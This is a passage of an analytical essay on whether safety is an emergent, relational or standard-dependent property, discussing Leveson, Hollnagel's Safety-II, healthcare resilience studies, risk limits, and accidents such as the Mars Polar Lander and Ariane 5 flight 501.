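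Two valleys could have identical plants, winds and villages, with each plant giving every villager a 5 in 100,000 chance of death a year. If one valley's regulator tolerates 10 in 100,000 and the other's tolerates 1 in 100,000, the first plant is safe by Guide 51's definition and the second is not. Safety in this sense therefore does not supervene on the plant, or even on the whole valley if the regulator's office is elsewhere. A defender of emergence could answer the earlier example of a village downwind by treating the plant and the village as one system, but that does not work here because the two combined systems are also identical.

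One reply is that people's attitudes are facts too. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk by what society actually accepts, which a survey or a look at the law could establish. If two countries are exact duplicates, down to their voters and regulators, their plants will be equally safe. Safety therefore still supervenes on the system if the stakeholders count as part of it.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because it does not settle which attitudes matter. In the first valley, the regulator may tolerate 10 in 100,000 while the villagers tolerate only 1. The plant is then safe by the regulator's standard but not by the villagers', even within a single country. A complete list of everyone's attitudes would include both, and somebody would still have to choose between them.

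Another reply is that standards do not change so easily, because "tolerable" may mean what people *ought* to tolerate rather than what they do. A regulator who doubles a limit can then be wrong, and the plant stays as unsafe as before. A research project described on the European Union's portal CORDIS supports a similar view. It treats risk and safety as "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate, as "cruel" does, and concludes that the evaluation does not undermine their objective side. If "tolerable" has this meaning, the two valleys must be equally safe unless something relevant differs between them. That restores supervenience, but a change in the official limit alone then no longer counts as a change in safety.

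A defender of emergence can concede less by holding the standard constant. Once everybody agrees on a limit of 1 in 10,000, the plant's safety depends only on its risk, which may come from two valves that are dangerous together but harmless apart. A change in the regulator's limit doesn't affect that risk and, like a change in surroundings, is no evidence about how the valves combine.

### Limits that imitate emergence

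Standards can also make a simple sum look like an emergent property. Suppose three storage tanks on one site each give the same neighbour a 4 in 100,000 chance of death a year. HSE's limit is 10 in 100,000, so each tank would pass if checked separately, but the site would fail because the combined risk is 12 in 100,000.

Although this resembles the batch reactor, where every component worked but the plant was dangerous, the tanks do not affect one another. The inspector could have found the problem by adding three numbers. The parts pass and the whole fails only because a yes-or-no limit is applied to risks that add up. If the limit were 2 in 10,000, the mismatch would disappear. So finding that every part is safe and the whole is unsafe doesn't establish emergence in Leveson's sense, unless somebody also checks that the total risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks.

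A standard can determine whether harms add up. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West recount that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, described a way of valuing harm in which each further day of a person's disability counts as worse than the last. One person disabled for a year is then worse than 365 people each disabled for a day. If a person's first day counts as one unit of harm, the second as two, and so on, the one person's year totals 66,795 units, while the 365 people's single days total 365. If every day counts as one unit, both total 365.

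When all days count the same, rearranging the harm among people leaves the total unchanged, as Wimsatt's intersubstitution condition requires. Under Starr's scheme, rearranging the harm changes the total. Whether total harm is aggregative can therefore depend on a choice about values, even when the number of injuries and how the plant works are the same. This seems to be the one place where standards directly affect emergence, though only in Wimsatt's undemanding sense.

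### Whose standards apply

Some writers accept that standards matter but disagree about who should set them. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should only measure the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West use this argument to criticise AI companies and AI safety organisations, which they accuse of setting their own levels of tolerable risk for military AI under the pretext of an arms race with China. They want elected representatives and regulators to set these levels, as happened with nuclear power.

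Possible safety thresholds vary widely. Starr recommended an upper bound for nuclear power of 1 death a year per 10,000 people, the same as HSE's later limit for the public, and a much lower design target of 1 per 100 million. (Khlaaf and Myers West's footnote converts the target to 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which should be 0.01.) A reactor that causes 1 death a year per million people would meet the bound comfortably but exceed the target by a factor of 100.

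HSE developed its figures through a public process. In 1988 it published an account of how it judged nuclear risks, as Sir Frank Layfield had recommended in a report on nuclear power, and it later extended the approach to other industries. It received over 150 responses to a draft of *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, most of them favourable. Such consultation partly answers Leveson's question about who decides what is reasonable, but it does not guarantee that the people most at risk replied.

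People also dispute which losses matter. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The blueprint addressed harms such as discrimination in ordinary use, while the bill mainly addressed mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang also cites a speech by Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, who asked whether a deepfake made by an abusive partner was not existential for the woman it threatened. Wang takes her to be asking "safety for whom?" People who answer that question differently can accept all the same test results for a model and still disagree about whether it is safe.

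## Safety as something a system does

Both the claim that safety is emergent and the objection to it treat safety as a property of a system. Resilience engineering, Hollnagel's school, starts from the idea that safety is "something a system does, rather than something a system has", as Hollnagel (2008) writes in *From protection to resilience*. He cites a 2006 book that he edited with David Woods and Leveson, who has since become one of his main critics.

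If safety is an activity, like swimming, then asking whether it is an emergent property may seem like a mistake, because an activity isn't a property. Whether it is a mistake depends on what the activity is and what makes it possible.

### Safety-I and Safety-II

Hollnagel uses the name Safety-I for what he sees as the usual view, that a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. According to *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, people who hold this view assume that accidents happen because a component has failed, so safety managers look for the failed component and repair it or add a barrier. They regard people mainly as a hazard, because people are the most variable components.

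In Safety-II, a system is instead safe when as many things as possible go right. The white paper also describes this as the system's ability to function as required under varying conditions. Managers who adopt Safety-II study everyday work as well as accidents, and regard people as the resource that keeps the work going.

The white paper's argument for the change starts with the point that traditional safety managers study only failures. If something goes wrong once in 10,000 times, they study that one case and not the 9,999 times it goes right. They also have less to measure as they succeed, since a perfectly safe hospital would have no accidents to count.

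The two definitions rank any two hospitals the same way, as long as both hospitals give the same number of treatments and each treatment goes either right or wrong. If a hospital gives 10,000 treatments and 100 go wrong, 9,900 go right. Cutting the failures to 50 raises the successes to 9,950. The more important difference between the two views is in how they explain success and failure.

### Why the same adjustment can succeed or fail

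In explaining Safety-II, Hollnagel argues that nobody can write a complete procedure for a system unless they know how it works, can describe it quickly and without too much detail, and can finish the description before the system changes. He thinks most systems that matter for industrial safety no longer meet these conditions. Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem. The white paper mentions health systems that technically have over 2,000 policies in force and would come to a halt if staff continuously consulted them all.

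People therefore adjust their work to the conditions they find. Verhagen, De Vos and colleagues (2022), in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, give the example of an emergency department whose written instructions assume there are enough staff and beds for everyone who arrives. When there aren't, clinicians order tests early, see other patients while they wait for the results, and use an assessment unit for extra space. The clinicians have limited time and information, so these adjustments are approximate.

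The adjustments people make to get their work done are good enough most of the time. Suppose a doctor sees a second patient during the 40 minutes that a first patient's blood test takes. This shortens the queue and usually harms nobody. One night, the laboratory finishes early and reports a dangerous result. The nurse who would normally notice it is helping in another room, also for a good reason, so the first patient waits half an hour for urgent treatment even though neither the doctor nor the nurse has done anything unusual.

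Hollnagel concludes that success and failure come from the same adjustments, so managers who try to stop people adjusting will also prevent many successes. *False Dawns and New Horizons in Patient Safety Research and Practice* (Mannion and Braithwaite, 2017) likewise argues that the same behaviours produce both good and poor care.

Leveson says she finds it hard to understand Hollnagel's claim that things happen in the same way regardless of the outcome, and complains that his books contain almost no examples. But she describes a real case that fits the claim well, in which a nurse did the same thing as before with a different result. The nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. The nurse had never given it before similar operations, and no patient had suffered. This operation was new to the hospital and did require the drug, but nobody had told the nurse. The doctor was confused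 about who was responsible, the usual handover didn't cover the drug, and the electronic record didn't show whose job it was.

The case is also evidence of emergence, at least in the ordinary engineering sense. The old handover was adequate for the old operations, and the new operation would have been safe with a better handover. The danger came from combining the old handover with the new operation, as it did with the valves of the batch reactor. Since the operation was part of the hospital's own work, the danger could arise without any change in the hospital's surroundings.

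### Four abilities in a hospital

Hollnagel says a resilient organisation needs four abilities: to respond, monitor, anticipate and learn. Verhagen and colleagues illustrate them with a hospital during the Covid-19 pandemic. To put numbers on their example, suppose the hospital has 100 beds for Covid patients, 40 of them are occupied, and the number of patients doubles every week.

- To *monitor* the situation, staff track the number of Covid patients and the number of colleagues who are off sick.
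- To *anticipate* what is coming, planners project 80 patients next week and 160 the week after, which is 60 more than the hospital has beds for.
- To *respond*, managers change the staff rota and move non-urgent services into the community, which frees 60 more beds.
- To *learn*, staff review the wave afterwards. They might find that they ran short of nurses before they ran short of beds, and decide to change the rota earlier next time.

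The abilities depend on one another. An organisation that fails to monitor a new risk cannot respond to it properly, as Wiig, Aase and colleagues (2020) explain in *Defining the boundaries and operational concepts of resilience*. If this hospital counted patients but not sick nurses, it might free 60 beds that nobody could staff.

### From "does" back to "has"

When people ask whether a hospital is safe, they usually want to know whether it could respond to emergencies that haven't happened yet. A hospital may have this ability even on a quiet night with no emergencies, just as a swimmer sitting on the beach can still swim. Such an ability is a property of the hospital. One could argue that safety is not an emergent property because it is an activity and no activity is a property, but the first premise is weak, since safety in this sense is an ability.

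Resilience engineers themselves describe safety as an ability. The 2008 paper that says safety is something a system does also proposes to define it as the system's resilience, "its ability to adapt and adjust". Hollnagel's later account is more careful. According to Wiig and colleagues, he holds that resilience is a characteristic of performance, and that an organisation can at most have the *potential* for it, meaning a capacity to act in certain ways under certain conditions. But such a capacity is a disposition, which is a kind of property. *Government Actions and Their Relation to Resilience in Healthcare*, a study of the pandemic in New South Wales and Ontario, describes the four potentials as together forming "the systemic property of resilience".

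People's ability to respond also depends on their equipment. At Fukushima, the operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded the electrical equipment in the basement, and without power they couldn't see what was happening in the reactors. Leveson uses the accident to argue that people can be resilient only if designers give them timely information about the state of the system and a way to change it. *On the epistemology of resilience in public health*, a 2025 paper that draws on Hollnagel's work, also argues that organisations must design for resilience and not rely only on individuals to adapt.

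Some things are safe without doing anything. Once a company shuts down a chemical plant and removes all the chemicals, the plant can't poison anyone, even if nobody works there again. Hollnagel's slogan fits hospitals and control rooms, where people have to control dangers, better than it fits an empty building.

Even where safety consists of activity, the activity may be emergent. Safety-II authors often call outcomes emergent, although they disagree with Leveson about what the word means, and *On the epistemology of resilience in public health* describes resilient performance as emerging from the four abilities. So Safety-II offers little support for the claim that safety isn't emergent.

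However, these authors mostly apply "emergent" to outcomes and performance, and an emergent outcome doesn't establish that the underlying capacity is emergent. A defender of emergence still has to show that the capacity depends on how the parts work together. Suppose the monitors on a hospital ward detect 90% of patients who are getting dangerously worse, and a team reaches 80% of those detected in time. The ward rescues 72 of every 100 patients who are getting dangerously worse. Like the reliability of the two pumps, this capacity is emergent by Wimsatt's test. It isn't emergent by Leveson's stricter test as long as an analyst can measure the monitors and the team separately and multiply the results.

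Now suppose the ward makes its monitors more sensitive. They detect 99% of the patients but also produce many more false alarms, so the team reaches only 60% of the detected patients in time. An analyst who assumed the team would perform as before would predict 79 rescues in every 100, but the ward achieves only about 59. Combining the separate measurements no longer predicts the number of rescues correctly, so the capacity is emergent in Leveson's sense too.

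Safety-II does support step 2 of the objection, because it makes safety depend on the conditions a system has to cope with. *Measurement of resilience potential*, which develops a method for assessing emergency departments, defines resilience as an "intrinsic ability" of a health care system. An exact copy of the Covid hospital could indeed free 60 beds in any city with the same community services, but whether 60 beds are enough depends on the local epidemic. The hospital's safety therefore depends partly on its surroundings, but this does not count against emergence.

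### Safety that people have to keep producing

The slogan that safety is something a system does is more useful as a point about how long a system stays safe without attention. A bridge needs maintenance but can usually stand for months unattended, while patients on a ward may be in danger within minutes if staff stop checking on them.

Suppose nurses on a ward prepare 1,000 doses of a drug each week and get five wrong. A second nurse checks the doses and catches every mistake in those checked. If 99% of doses are checked, a wrong dose reaches a patient about once every 20 weeks. If staff shortages reduce this to 80%, it happens about once a week. The risk from wrong doses is then 20 times as high, even though the ward has the same drugs, the same written procedure and the same good record from last year.

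Leveson agrees that past safety doesn't guarantee future safety. The example also doesn't support the idea that safety is purely relational. The ward became more dangerous because its staff stopped working together in the same way, and the world outside the ward need not have changed.

### When more goes right and more goes wrong

Leveson criticised Safety-II's definition of safety in 2020 and restated the criticism in her 2026 paper. She objects that Hollnagel never defines "goes right". Something has gone right if patients enjoy their hospital meals, but that has little to do with safety. Something has also gone right if a hospital raises its profits by employing fewer people, but that may reduce safety.

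Her main example is a chemical plant that meets its daily production quota but pollutes its surroundings. If the managers run the equipment harder, the number of things that go right and the number that go wrong can both rise. The plant might meet its quota on 350 days a year instead of 300, but have three toxic leaks a year instead of one.

A defender of the white paper's definition can answer that things did not go right on a day with a toxic leak. The fuller definition counts only outcomes that are both "intended and acceptable". But then somebody has to say which outcomes are unacceptable, which is also what Leveson asks stakeholders to do. She also points out that if "goes right" just means that no accident happens, Hollnagel's claim that it matters more for things to go right than for them not to go wrong becomes empty, because it then means that avoiding accidents matters more than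 avoiding accidents.

Counting successes also causes a problem when the amount of work changes. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients one year and harms 100 of them, then treats 12,000 the next year and harms 144. Successes have risen from 9,900 to 11,856. According to the white paper, more acceptable outcomes mean a higher level of safety, so the hospital has become safer. But each patient's risk of harm has risen from 1% to 1.2%. Defenders could avoid this result by using the percentage of successes, but that percentage is 100% minus the failure rate, so Safety-II would then measure the same thing as Safety-I. Leveson seems right that Safety-II is not a good *definition* of safety, though it may still be good advice about what to study.

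She doubts that advice too, because people learn little about rare accidents from success. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and gradual changes in how they used it caused it to give a patient a massive overdose. If a machine overdoses 1 patient in 1,000, it has about a 61% chance of treating 500 patients without an overdose. A machine that is ten times as safe has about a 95% chance. A hospital with 500 successes in a row therefore has only weak evidence about which kind of machine it owns.

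Leveson cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who suggested that people trying to work efficiently tend to drift towards the limits of safe behaviour. If they skip a step and nothing bad happens, they may conclude that the step was unnecessary.

### Replies from Safety-II researchers

Leveson also argues that Safety-I is a straw man, because nearly every industry tries to prevent accidents before they happen. Hospitals, for example, sterilise their instruments before any outbreak occurs. Verhagen and colleagues, who support Safety-II but discuss its problems openly, largely accept this point. They concede that safety science may be too varied to fit under one label, and call for a less antagonistic debate. They recommend standard routines for repetitive work, such as in highly specialised clinics, and more freedom to adapt when treating patients with several complicated illnesses.

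This is at most a small change of position, because the white paper had already recommended combining the two approaches in 2015, before Leveson's criticism. It accepted that most adverse events are simple enough for familiar methods, and warned readers to stay alert to the possibility of failure.

The best defence of learning from success is that Safety-II researchers study how people succeed and don't just count successes. Verhagen and colleagues describe a secretary who kept a personal checklist for patients taking blood-thinning drugs around the time of surgery. The secretary was not formally responsible for this, but would phone the doctors if a treatment plan looked unusual. The checklist would not appear in a list of accidents, because it helped to prevent them. Someone who watched the secretary at work could learn that the patients' protection depended partly on one person, and ask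 what would happen when the secretary was on holiday.

Observing how the work is done answers Leveson's point about rare accidents, because a single observation can reveal a weakness that hundreds of good outcomes would not. But the observer has to know that a mistake with blood-thinning drugs can kill, so Safety-II still relies on the knowledge of hazards that Leveson puts first.

Verhagen and colleagues are less convincing about measurement. They find it paradoxical to judge Safety-II by counting adverse events, and suggest assessing abilities such as learning and responding the way educators assess professional skills. Such assessments could be useful, but a hospital might score well on all four abilities and still harm as many patients as before. If the abilities keep patients safe, improving them should eventually reduce harm, which researchers can check.

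### What studies of Safety-II have measured

Researchers have seldom checked whether learning from work that goes well reduces harm to patients. Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well*, screened 5,298 records and found 22 articles describing 16 tools for learning from successful healthcare work. The review left out Hollnagel's own method of analysis, which earlier reviews had covered. Most of the studies assessed whether a tool gave insight into everyday work or improved staff wellbeing, and few assessed outcomes for patients. In one study, a children's intensive care unit sent staff positive feedback for prescribing antibiotics well, and its antibiotic use fell by 6.5%, which is a change in what staff did rather than a measure of how many patients came to harm.

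Other research describes work without testing any change to it. *Capacities for resilience in healthcare* (2022) sorted qualitative data from different healthcare settings into ten capacities, with 244 instances of "structure" and 208 of "learning". These counts don't measure how safe the organisations were.

*No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture* (Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled study of a recovery unit for surgical patients at a Norwegian university hospital. From November 2022, staff could scan a code with their phones to report a colleague's excellent work. The colleague received the praise by text message, and a small team chose some of the reports to discuss in more depth. An intensive care unit at the same hospital, which did not adopt the scheme, was the comparison.

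The researchers used four rounds of the hospital's yearly staff survey, two from before the scheme began and two from its first 16 months. They had 255 completed surveys from the recovery unit and 394 from the comparison unit. Relative to the changes in the comparison unit, work engagement, teamwork and working conditions improved slightly, and the safety climate (which includes whether staff feel able to speak up about problems) became slightly worse. None of these differences was statistically significant.

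The regression results imply that the share of positive answers about safety climate fell from about 90% to 89% in the recovery unit and rose from about 84% to 85% in the comparison unit. Relative to the comparison unit, the odds of a positive answer in the recovery unit changed by a factor of 0.86 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.58 to 1.27), so the study can't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. Scores of around 90% left little room for improvement. The two units also differed in how ill their patients were and how much training their nurses had.

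This study tested whether a change had an effect, rather than only describing work. But it measured what staff thought about their workplace and did not count adverse events. A null result on the survey is therefore some evidence against the scheme's claimed benefits for staff, but little evidence about whether patients became safer.

Murray, Baird and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the safety and experience of transitions from hospital to home*, randomly assigned 42 hospital wards in the north of England either to continue as usual or to help patients aged 75 and over learn more about their care and do more for themselves before going home. Within 30 days of leaving, 436 of 2,525 patients from the wards with the new approach had an unplanned readmission (17%), compared with 459 of 2,422 from the other wards (19%). This difference, on the trial's main outcome, was not statistically significant.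 But patients from the wards with the new approach had 13% fewer readmissions over 90 days, and those in a smaller follow-up group reported fewer safety problems in the first 30 days. Both results were statistically significant, though the researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

The approach was based on a theory about building resilience in patients, so the trial is at best indirect evidence about Safety-II, which mostly concerns how staff adapt. It does show that researchers can run a randomised trial of this size in ordinary wards. A trial of a Safety-II method would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the proportion of patients harmed from 10% to 8%. It would need more to allow for similarities between patients on the same ward.

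## Whether safety can be both emergent and relational

The objection relies on a boundary between a system and its surroundings. When people build a village downwind of a chemical plant, the plant becomes less safe because of something outside it, and the critic says this is no evidence of emergence. A defender of emergence can reply by widening the boundary to include the wind, the villagers, the plant's operators and the officials who regulate it. The danger then comes from how the parts of this larger system affect one another. The defender accepts that the plant's safety is relational, but claims that the same danger is emergent in the larger system.

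### Moving the boundary

Leveson's account of systems allows this move. She calls a system "an abstraction, that is, a model conceived by the viewer". The aircraft, shops and people at an airport exist whatever anyone thinks, but somebody has to decide which to consider together, and for what purpose. The boundary need not be physical, and an analyst can redraw it when the purpose changes.

She also thinks people often draw the system's boundary too narrowly. Engineers tend to put only the technology inside it and leave people and organisations in the environment, while social scientists do the reverse. Leveson notes that aircraft are a small part of the air transport system, and that many of the most effective safety improvements in aviation changed the system's social and organisational parts. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly includes technical artefacts, people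 and institutions in the AI system, and treats safety as emergent across all three.

In *Assurance of System Safety*, a survey of methods for designing safe systems and arguing that they are safe, Gleirscher and Kugele (2019) read Leveson as supporting an even broader view, in which safety emerges from elements of both the system and its environment. Much of her writing supports this reading. In 2020 she explained "emergent" by saying that people can determine safety only by examining all the components working together, along with their environment. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she writes that losses arise in interactions "among humans, machines, and the environment". But she also gives the narrower view in that article, that safety emerges from interactions among a system's components.

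Counting a system's interactions with its environment as part of the system is slightly different from counting the environment itself. The philosopher Mario Bunge described systems in terms of their composition, environment, structure and mechanisms. DNV, a company that assesses the safety of ships and other technology, uses this scheme and includes a system's relationships with its environment in the system's structure. The plant's relation to the village is then part of the plant's structure, although the village is not one of the plant's parts.

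This helps the defender, because a danger that comes from that relation can belong to the plant and not only to the whole valley. But the scheme lists environment separately from composition, so the critic can still ask which of the two has changed.

### Two vehicles that meet head-on

Suppose driverless vehicles, each 2 metres wide, travel along the middle of a road 8 metres wide. When a vehicle detects something ahead, it moves 2.5 metres sideways. A-type vehicles always move to their own left, and B-type vehicles to their own right. Either type can pass a stationary obstacle 2 metres wide in the middle of the road, with half a metre to spare.

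An A-type vehicle travelling north now meets a B-type travelling south. The A-type moves to its left and the B-type to its right. Because they face opposite ways, both move west and collide. Two A-type vehicles would have passed safely, since one would have gone west and the other east, leaving a gap of 3 metres. Two B-type vehicles would also have passed safely.

The crash can be correctly described in two ways, depending on what counts as the system. If the system is the A-type vehicle, the oncoming vehicle is part of its environment. The A-type vehicle is safe on a road where it meets only its own type and unsafe where it meets B-types, though nothing about it has changed, which is the dependence on surroundings in step 2 of the objection. If the system is the pair of vehicles, the crash comes from how two harmless rules combine, as in the batch reactor.

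The danger of the mixed pair can't be calculated by giving each type of vehicle a danger score and adding the two scores. If A-types score 2 and B-types score 6, two A-types total 4, two B-types total 12 and a mixed pair totals 8. Whatever the scores, the mixed pair's total is halfway between the other two. Any scores that put both matched pairs below the limit for a safe meeting would therefore put the mixed pair below it too, yet the mixed pair is the one that crashes. By contrast, the risks of the three storage tanks in the section on standards did add up, and only their total exceeded the limit.

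The crash is also emergent in Leveson's more demanding sense. An engineer who knows that two vehicles can each avoid an obstacle, and that they will meet head-on, still cannot predict whether they will crash without knowing which way each one swerves. The direction of the swerve makes no difference when a vehicle meets a stationary obstacle.

Anyone who knows the two rules and the directions of travel can predict the crash, so it isn't strongly emergent. In a discussion on the blog Surfing Complexity (2024), one contributor says that human-factors specialists typically define emergent behaviour as new behaviour that arises where systems meet and is, by definition, unknown. On that definition, the crash would stop being emergent once someone compared the two rules, even though the vehicles would still collide for the same reason.

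The mix of vehicles on the road matters as well. If vehicles in a large fleet meet at random and 10% of them are B-types, an A-type crashes in 10% of its meetings and a B-type in 90%, and 18% of all meetings end in a crash. That overall figure rises to 50% when half the fleet is B-type and falls back to 18% when 90% of it is. Whichever type is rarer looks like the dangerous one.

An inspector would find nothing wrong with a B-type examined alone, but a regulator could prevent all these crashes by requiring every vehicle to move to its own left. Gleirscher and Kugele point out that once engineers have divided a system into components, they can restate its safety as a combination of the components' properties. Here the property would be "moves to its own left", which an inspector could check one vehicle at a time. But people need to have thought about pairs of vehicles to know to check this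 property.

### Aunts, weight and relations that add up

Critics can object that the wider boundary makes every relational property emergent. A woman is an aunt because her sister has a baby. If the three of them form one system, her being an aunt comes from relations among its parts, and nobody could discover it by examining her alone. Similarly, if an aircraft and the Earth form one system, the aircraft's weight comes from the attraction between them, so even weight would be emergent. If "emergent" covered all these cases, it would mean only "relational", and critics already accept that safety is relational, so calling it emergent would add nothing.

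A defender can answer that a relation makes a property emergent only if the relation's effects do not simply add up. The aircraft's weight is a sum, so it is not emergent. Being an aunt is not itself an effect on the woman, who may become one without knowing it. Having nieces and nephews can affect her, but often in ways that add up. If she has five and spends £20 on each one's birthday, she spends £100 a year. But if two nephews each play quietly alone and fight when together, the noise of their joint visits is emergent.

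An injury requires both something harmful and someone to be harmed. The warehouse vehicle injures a worker only if it lurches while the worker is within reach. The harm is therefore not the sum of what the vehicle and the worker would each produce alone, so it fails Wimsatt's linearity condition. By that standard, all harm would be emergent once the system included the victim, and the critic's complaint would be justified.

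Leveson's sense of emergence avoids this problem. Even if the workers count as part of the system, the greater danger at a busy warehouse is not emergent as long as engineers can calculate the injury rate by multiplying separate figures for the vehicle and the site. Multiplication doesn't work for the two vehicles on the road either, because the product of two different scores also lies between the products for the matched pairs.

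The wider-boundary reply therefore works for some relational dangers, such as the vehicles that swerve into each other, but not for others, such as Leveson's gun in a shopping mall. An analyst can estimate the gun's danger by measuring separately how it fires and how crowded the mall is, then combining the results, even when the system includes the shoppers.

### What the wider system leaves outside

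A wider system also has surroundings, as does every system an engineer assesses. Two A-type vehicles pass each other safely on the 8-metre road, but not on a bridge 6 metres wide. Each needs 3.5 metres on its own side of the centre line and has only 3, so both hit the sides of the bridge. The safety of the pair therefore depends on the road. If the analyst adds the road to the system, the safety of this larger system may still depend on whether the road is icy.

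DNV's example of an autonomous ship raises the same difficulty. To predict what nearby ships will do, the designers have to model those ships as systems too. But each of those ships has its own environment, which includes the first ship, so the designers have to stop modeling at some point.

This shows that widening the system's boundary does not make safety purely internal. It does not refute the reply, though, because the wider system's safety can be emergent and still depend on what lies outside, as a pendulum's frequency does.

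Leveson also has a good reason not to draw the boundary too widely, because her distinction between hazards and losses relies on leaving factors such as the wind outside the system. If the wind and the villagers are inside the boundary, a description of the hazard has to include the leak, which way the wind is blowing and who is in its path, and by the time all of those conditions are met, the loss has almost happened.

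Including the people who set standards causes a different problem, because a rule can do two things. If a regulator requires all vehicles to move left and manufacturers change their vehicles to comply, the regulator affects what happens on the road. Leveson gives a similar example, in which fuel-economy rules influence car design. Such rules belong in the system for the same reason as any other cause.

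People also use rules to judge what happens. Suppose two A-type vehicles pass 3 metres apart. One regulator requires a gap of at least 2 metres, and another requires at least 4. The pair is safe by the first standard and unsafe by the second, even if neither regulator has influenced any vehicle. Counting the regulators as parts of the system doesn't make this difference emergent, because comparing a gap with a limit is not an interaction between the vehicles and the regulator.

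### Changing one thing at a time

Since safety can depend on interaction, surroundings and standards all at once, an analyst needs a way to tell them apart. One way is to fix the boundary of the system and then make three changes separately:

1. **Change only the interaction.** Keep the same parts, surroundings and standard, but change the order, timing or connections of the parts. If this creates or removes the danger, and combining separate results for the parts would not have predicted it, the danger is emergent.
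2. **Change only the surroundings.** Put an exact copy of the system somewhere else, or change who is nearby. If the danger changes, it is environment-relative.
3. **Change only the standard.** Keep the system and its surroundings the same, but change which losses count or how much risk is tolerable. If the system goes from safe to unsafe or the reverse, its safety is norm-relative.

The first part's condition about separate results excludes cases like the reliability of the two pumps, which is emergent only in Wimsatt's less demanding sense. Someone who prefers that sense can drop the condition.

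The analyst could change only the interaction between the A-type and B-type vehicles by having them travel in the same direction. When they reached a stationary obstacle, they would move to opposite sides of the road and not collide. Taking two A-types to the narrow bridge would change only the surroundings. Choosing a different limit for arsenic in the same drinking water would change only the standard.

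The three parts of the test are independent, so a system may test positive on one, two or all of them. Real changes often affect more than one thing at once. Hot weather, for example, changes a processor's surroundings and also how its transistors behave. The analyst then has to imagine changing only one of these, even though no one could do so in practice.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. It sent no data during its descent, so investigators did not expect to find the cause. However, the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the Special Review Board set up by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, concluded that there was little doubt about the probable cause: the engines had shut down too early.

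Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The computer read each sensor every 10 milliseconds, and treated two touchdown signals in a row as a landing. It could not shut down the engines until the radar showed that the lander was 40 metres above the ground. According to the JPL Special Review Board, the failure probably happened like this:

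1. At about 1,500 metres, the legs unfolded, and the movement made at least one sensor give a brief false signal.
2. The signal lasted for two readings, so the software recorded a touchdown.
3. At 40 metres, the software checked the sensor. The false signal had stopped by then, so the sensor passed as healthy.
4. The software still had the record of a touchdown and could now act on it, so it shut down the engines.

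The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. Falling the last 40 metres in Martian gravity would have increased its speed to √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second, about nine times the planned landing speed of 2.4.

On the first part of the test, a change in timing would have prevented this failure without any change to the legs, sensors or engines. The Board noted that it would have been better not to read the sensors before the lander reached 40 metres, because the false signals would have ended by then. The length of a false signal mattered only in relation to the interval between the computer's readings. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never cover two readings, one of 20 or more always would, and one of 15 would do so about half the time.

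Separate tests of the parts did not reveal the danger. Engineers had seen the false signal in a test of the legs in June 1997, but reviewers who went through the code two weeks later did not consider it. When other engineers tested the software with a sensor permanently stuck on, it correctly ignored that sensor. The software read the sensors early as a precaution, because sudden changes in a computer's workload had caused problems on other missions. In June 1998, engineers did test the legs and the software together, but someone had wired the sensors incorrectly, and nobody repeated the full test after technicians fixed the wiring.

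The other two parts of the test give little reason to blame the surroundings or the standard. An exact copy sent to a smoother part of Mars would have unfolded its legs the same way and hit the ground just as fast. The verdict would be the same under any standard that counts the destruction of the spacecraft as a loss.

The failure counts as emergent even though the Board found that the programmers had not properly implemented the software. One missing line, which would have cleared the false record, was enough to cause the failure, and the programmers of the next lander added it. The engineers' requirements for the whole lander forbade any use of the sensor data above a set altitude, but the software's own specification left this out. The same code would have worked with sensors that gave no false signals. The missing line was therefore dangerous only in combination with the sensors, though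 anyone who had looked at both could have predicted the failure.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's designers had kept its software almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

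One part of the software aligned the unit before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds, as it had on Ariane 4. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number, which had stayed within that limit on Ariane 4, exceeded it. The conversion failed, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required.

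Leveson uses this accident to show that safety depends on context, because the unit stayed the same while the rocket around it changed. She is right if the unit is the system, since the rocket's speed is then part of the surroundings, and the second part of the test gives a positive result. But the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board was investigating the whole rocket, and the rocket's speed is not part of its own surroundings. The board found that the weather had played no part and that no other external factor was relevant.

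How the engineers defined the unit's environment contributed to the accident. They tested the unit against environmental factors more severely than Ariane 5 was expected to require. But the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit under the conditions of that flight. Simulations of the complete flight used software models in place of the real units.

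The conversion failure was relational but not necessarily emergent. If the specification had stated the unit's limit, an engineer could have compared it with the highest value expected on the new flight path, much as a buyer can check a chip's maximum temperature against the local climate. The Board said that specifications should be required to state such limits for every mission-critical device.

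The events that followed, however, came from interaction. An identical backup unit had stopped a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply and broke up under the force of the air.

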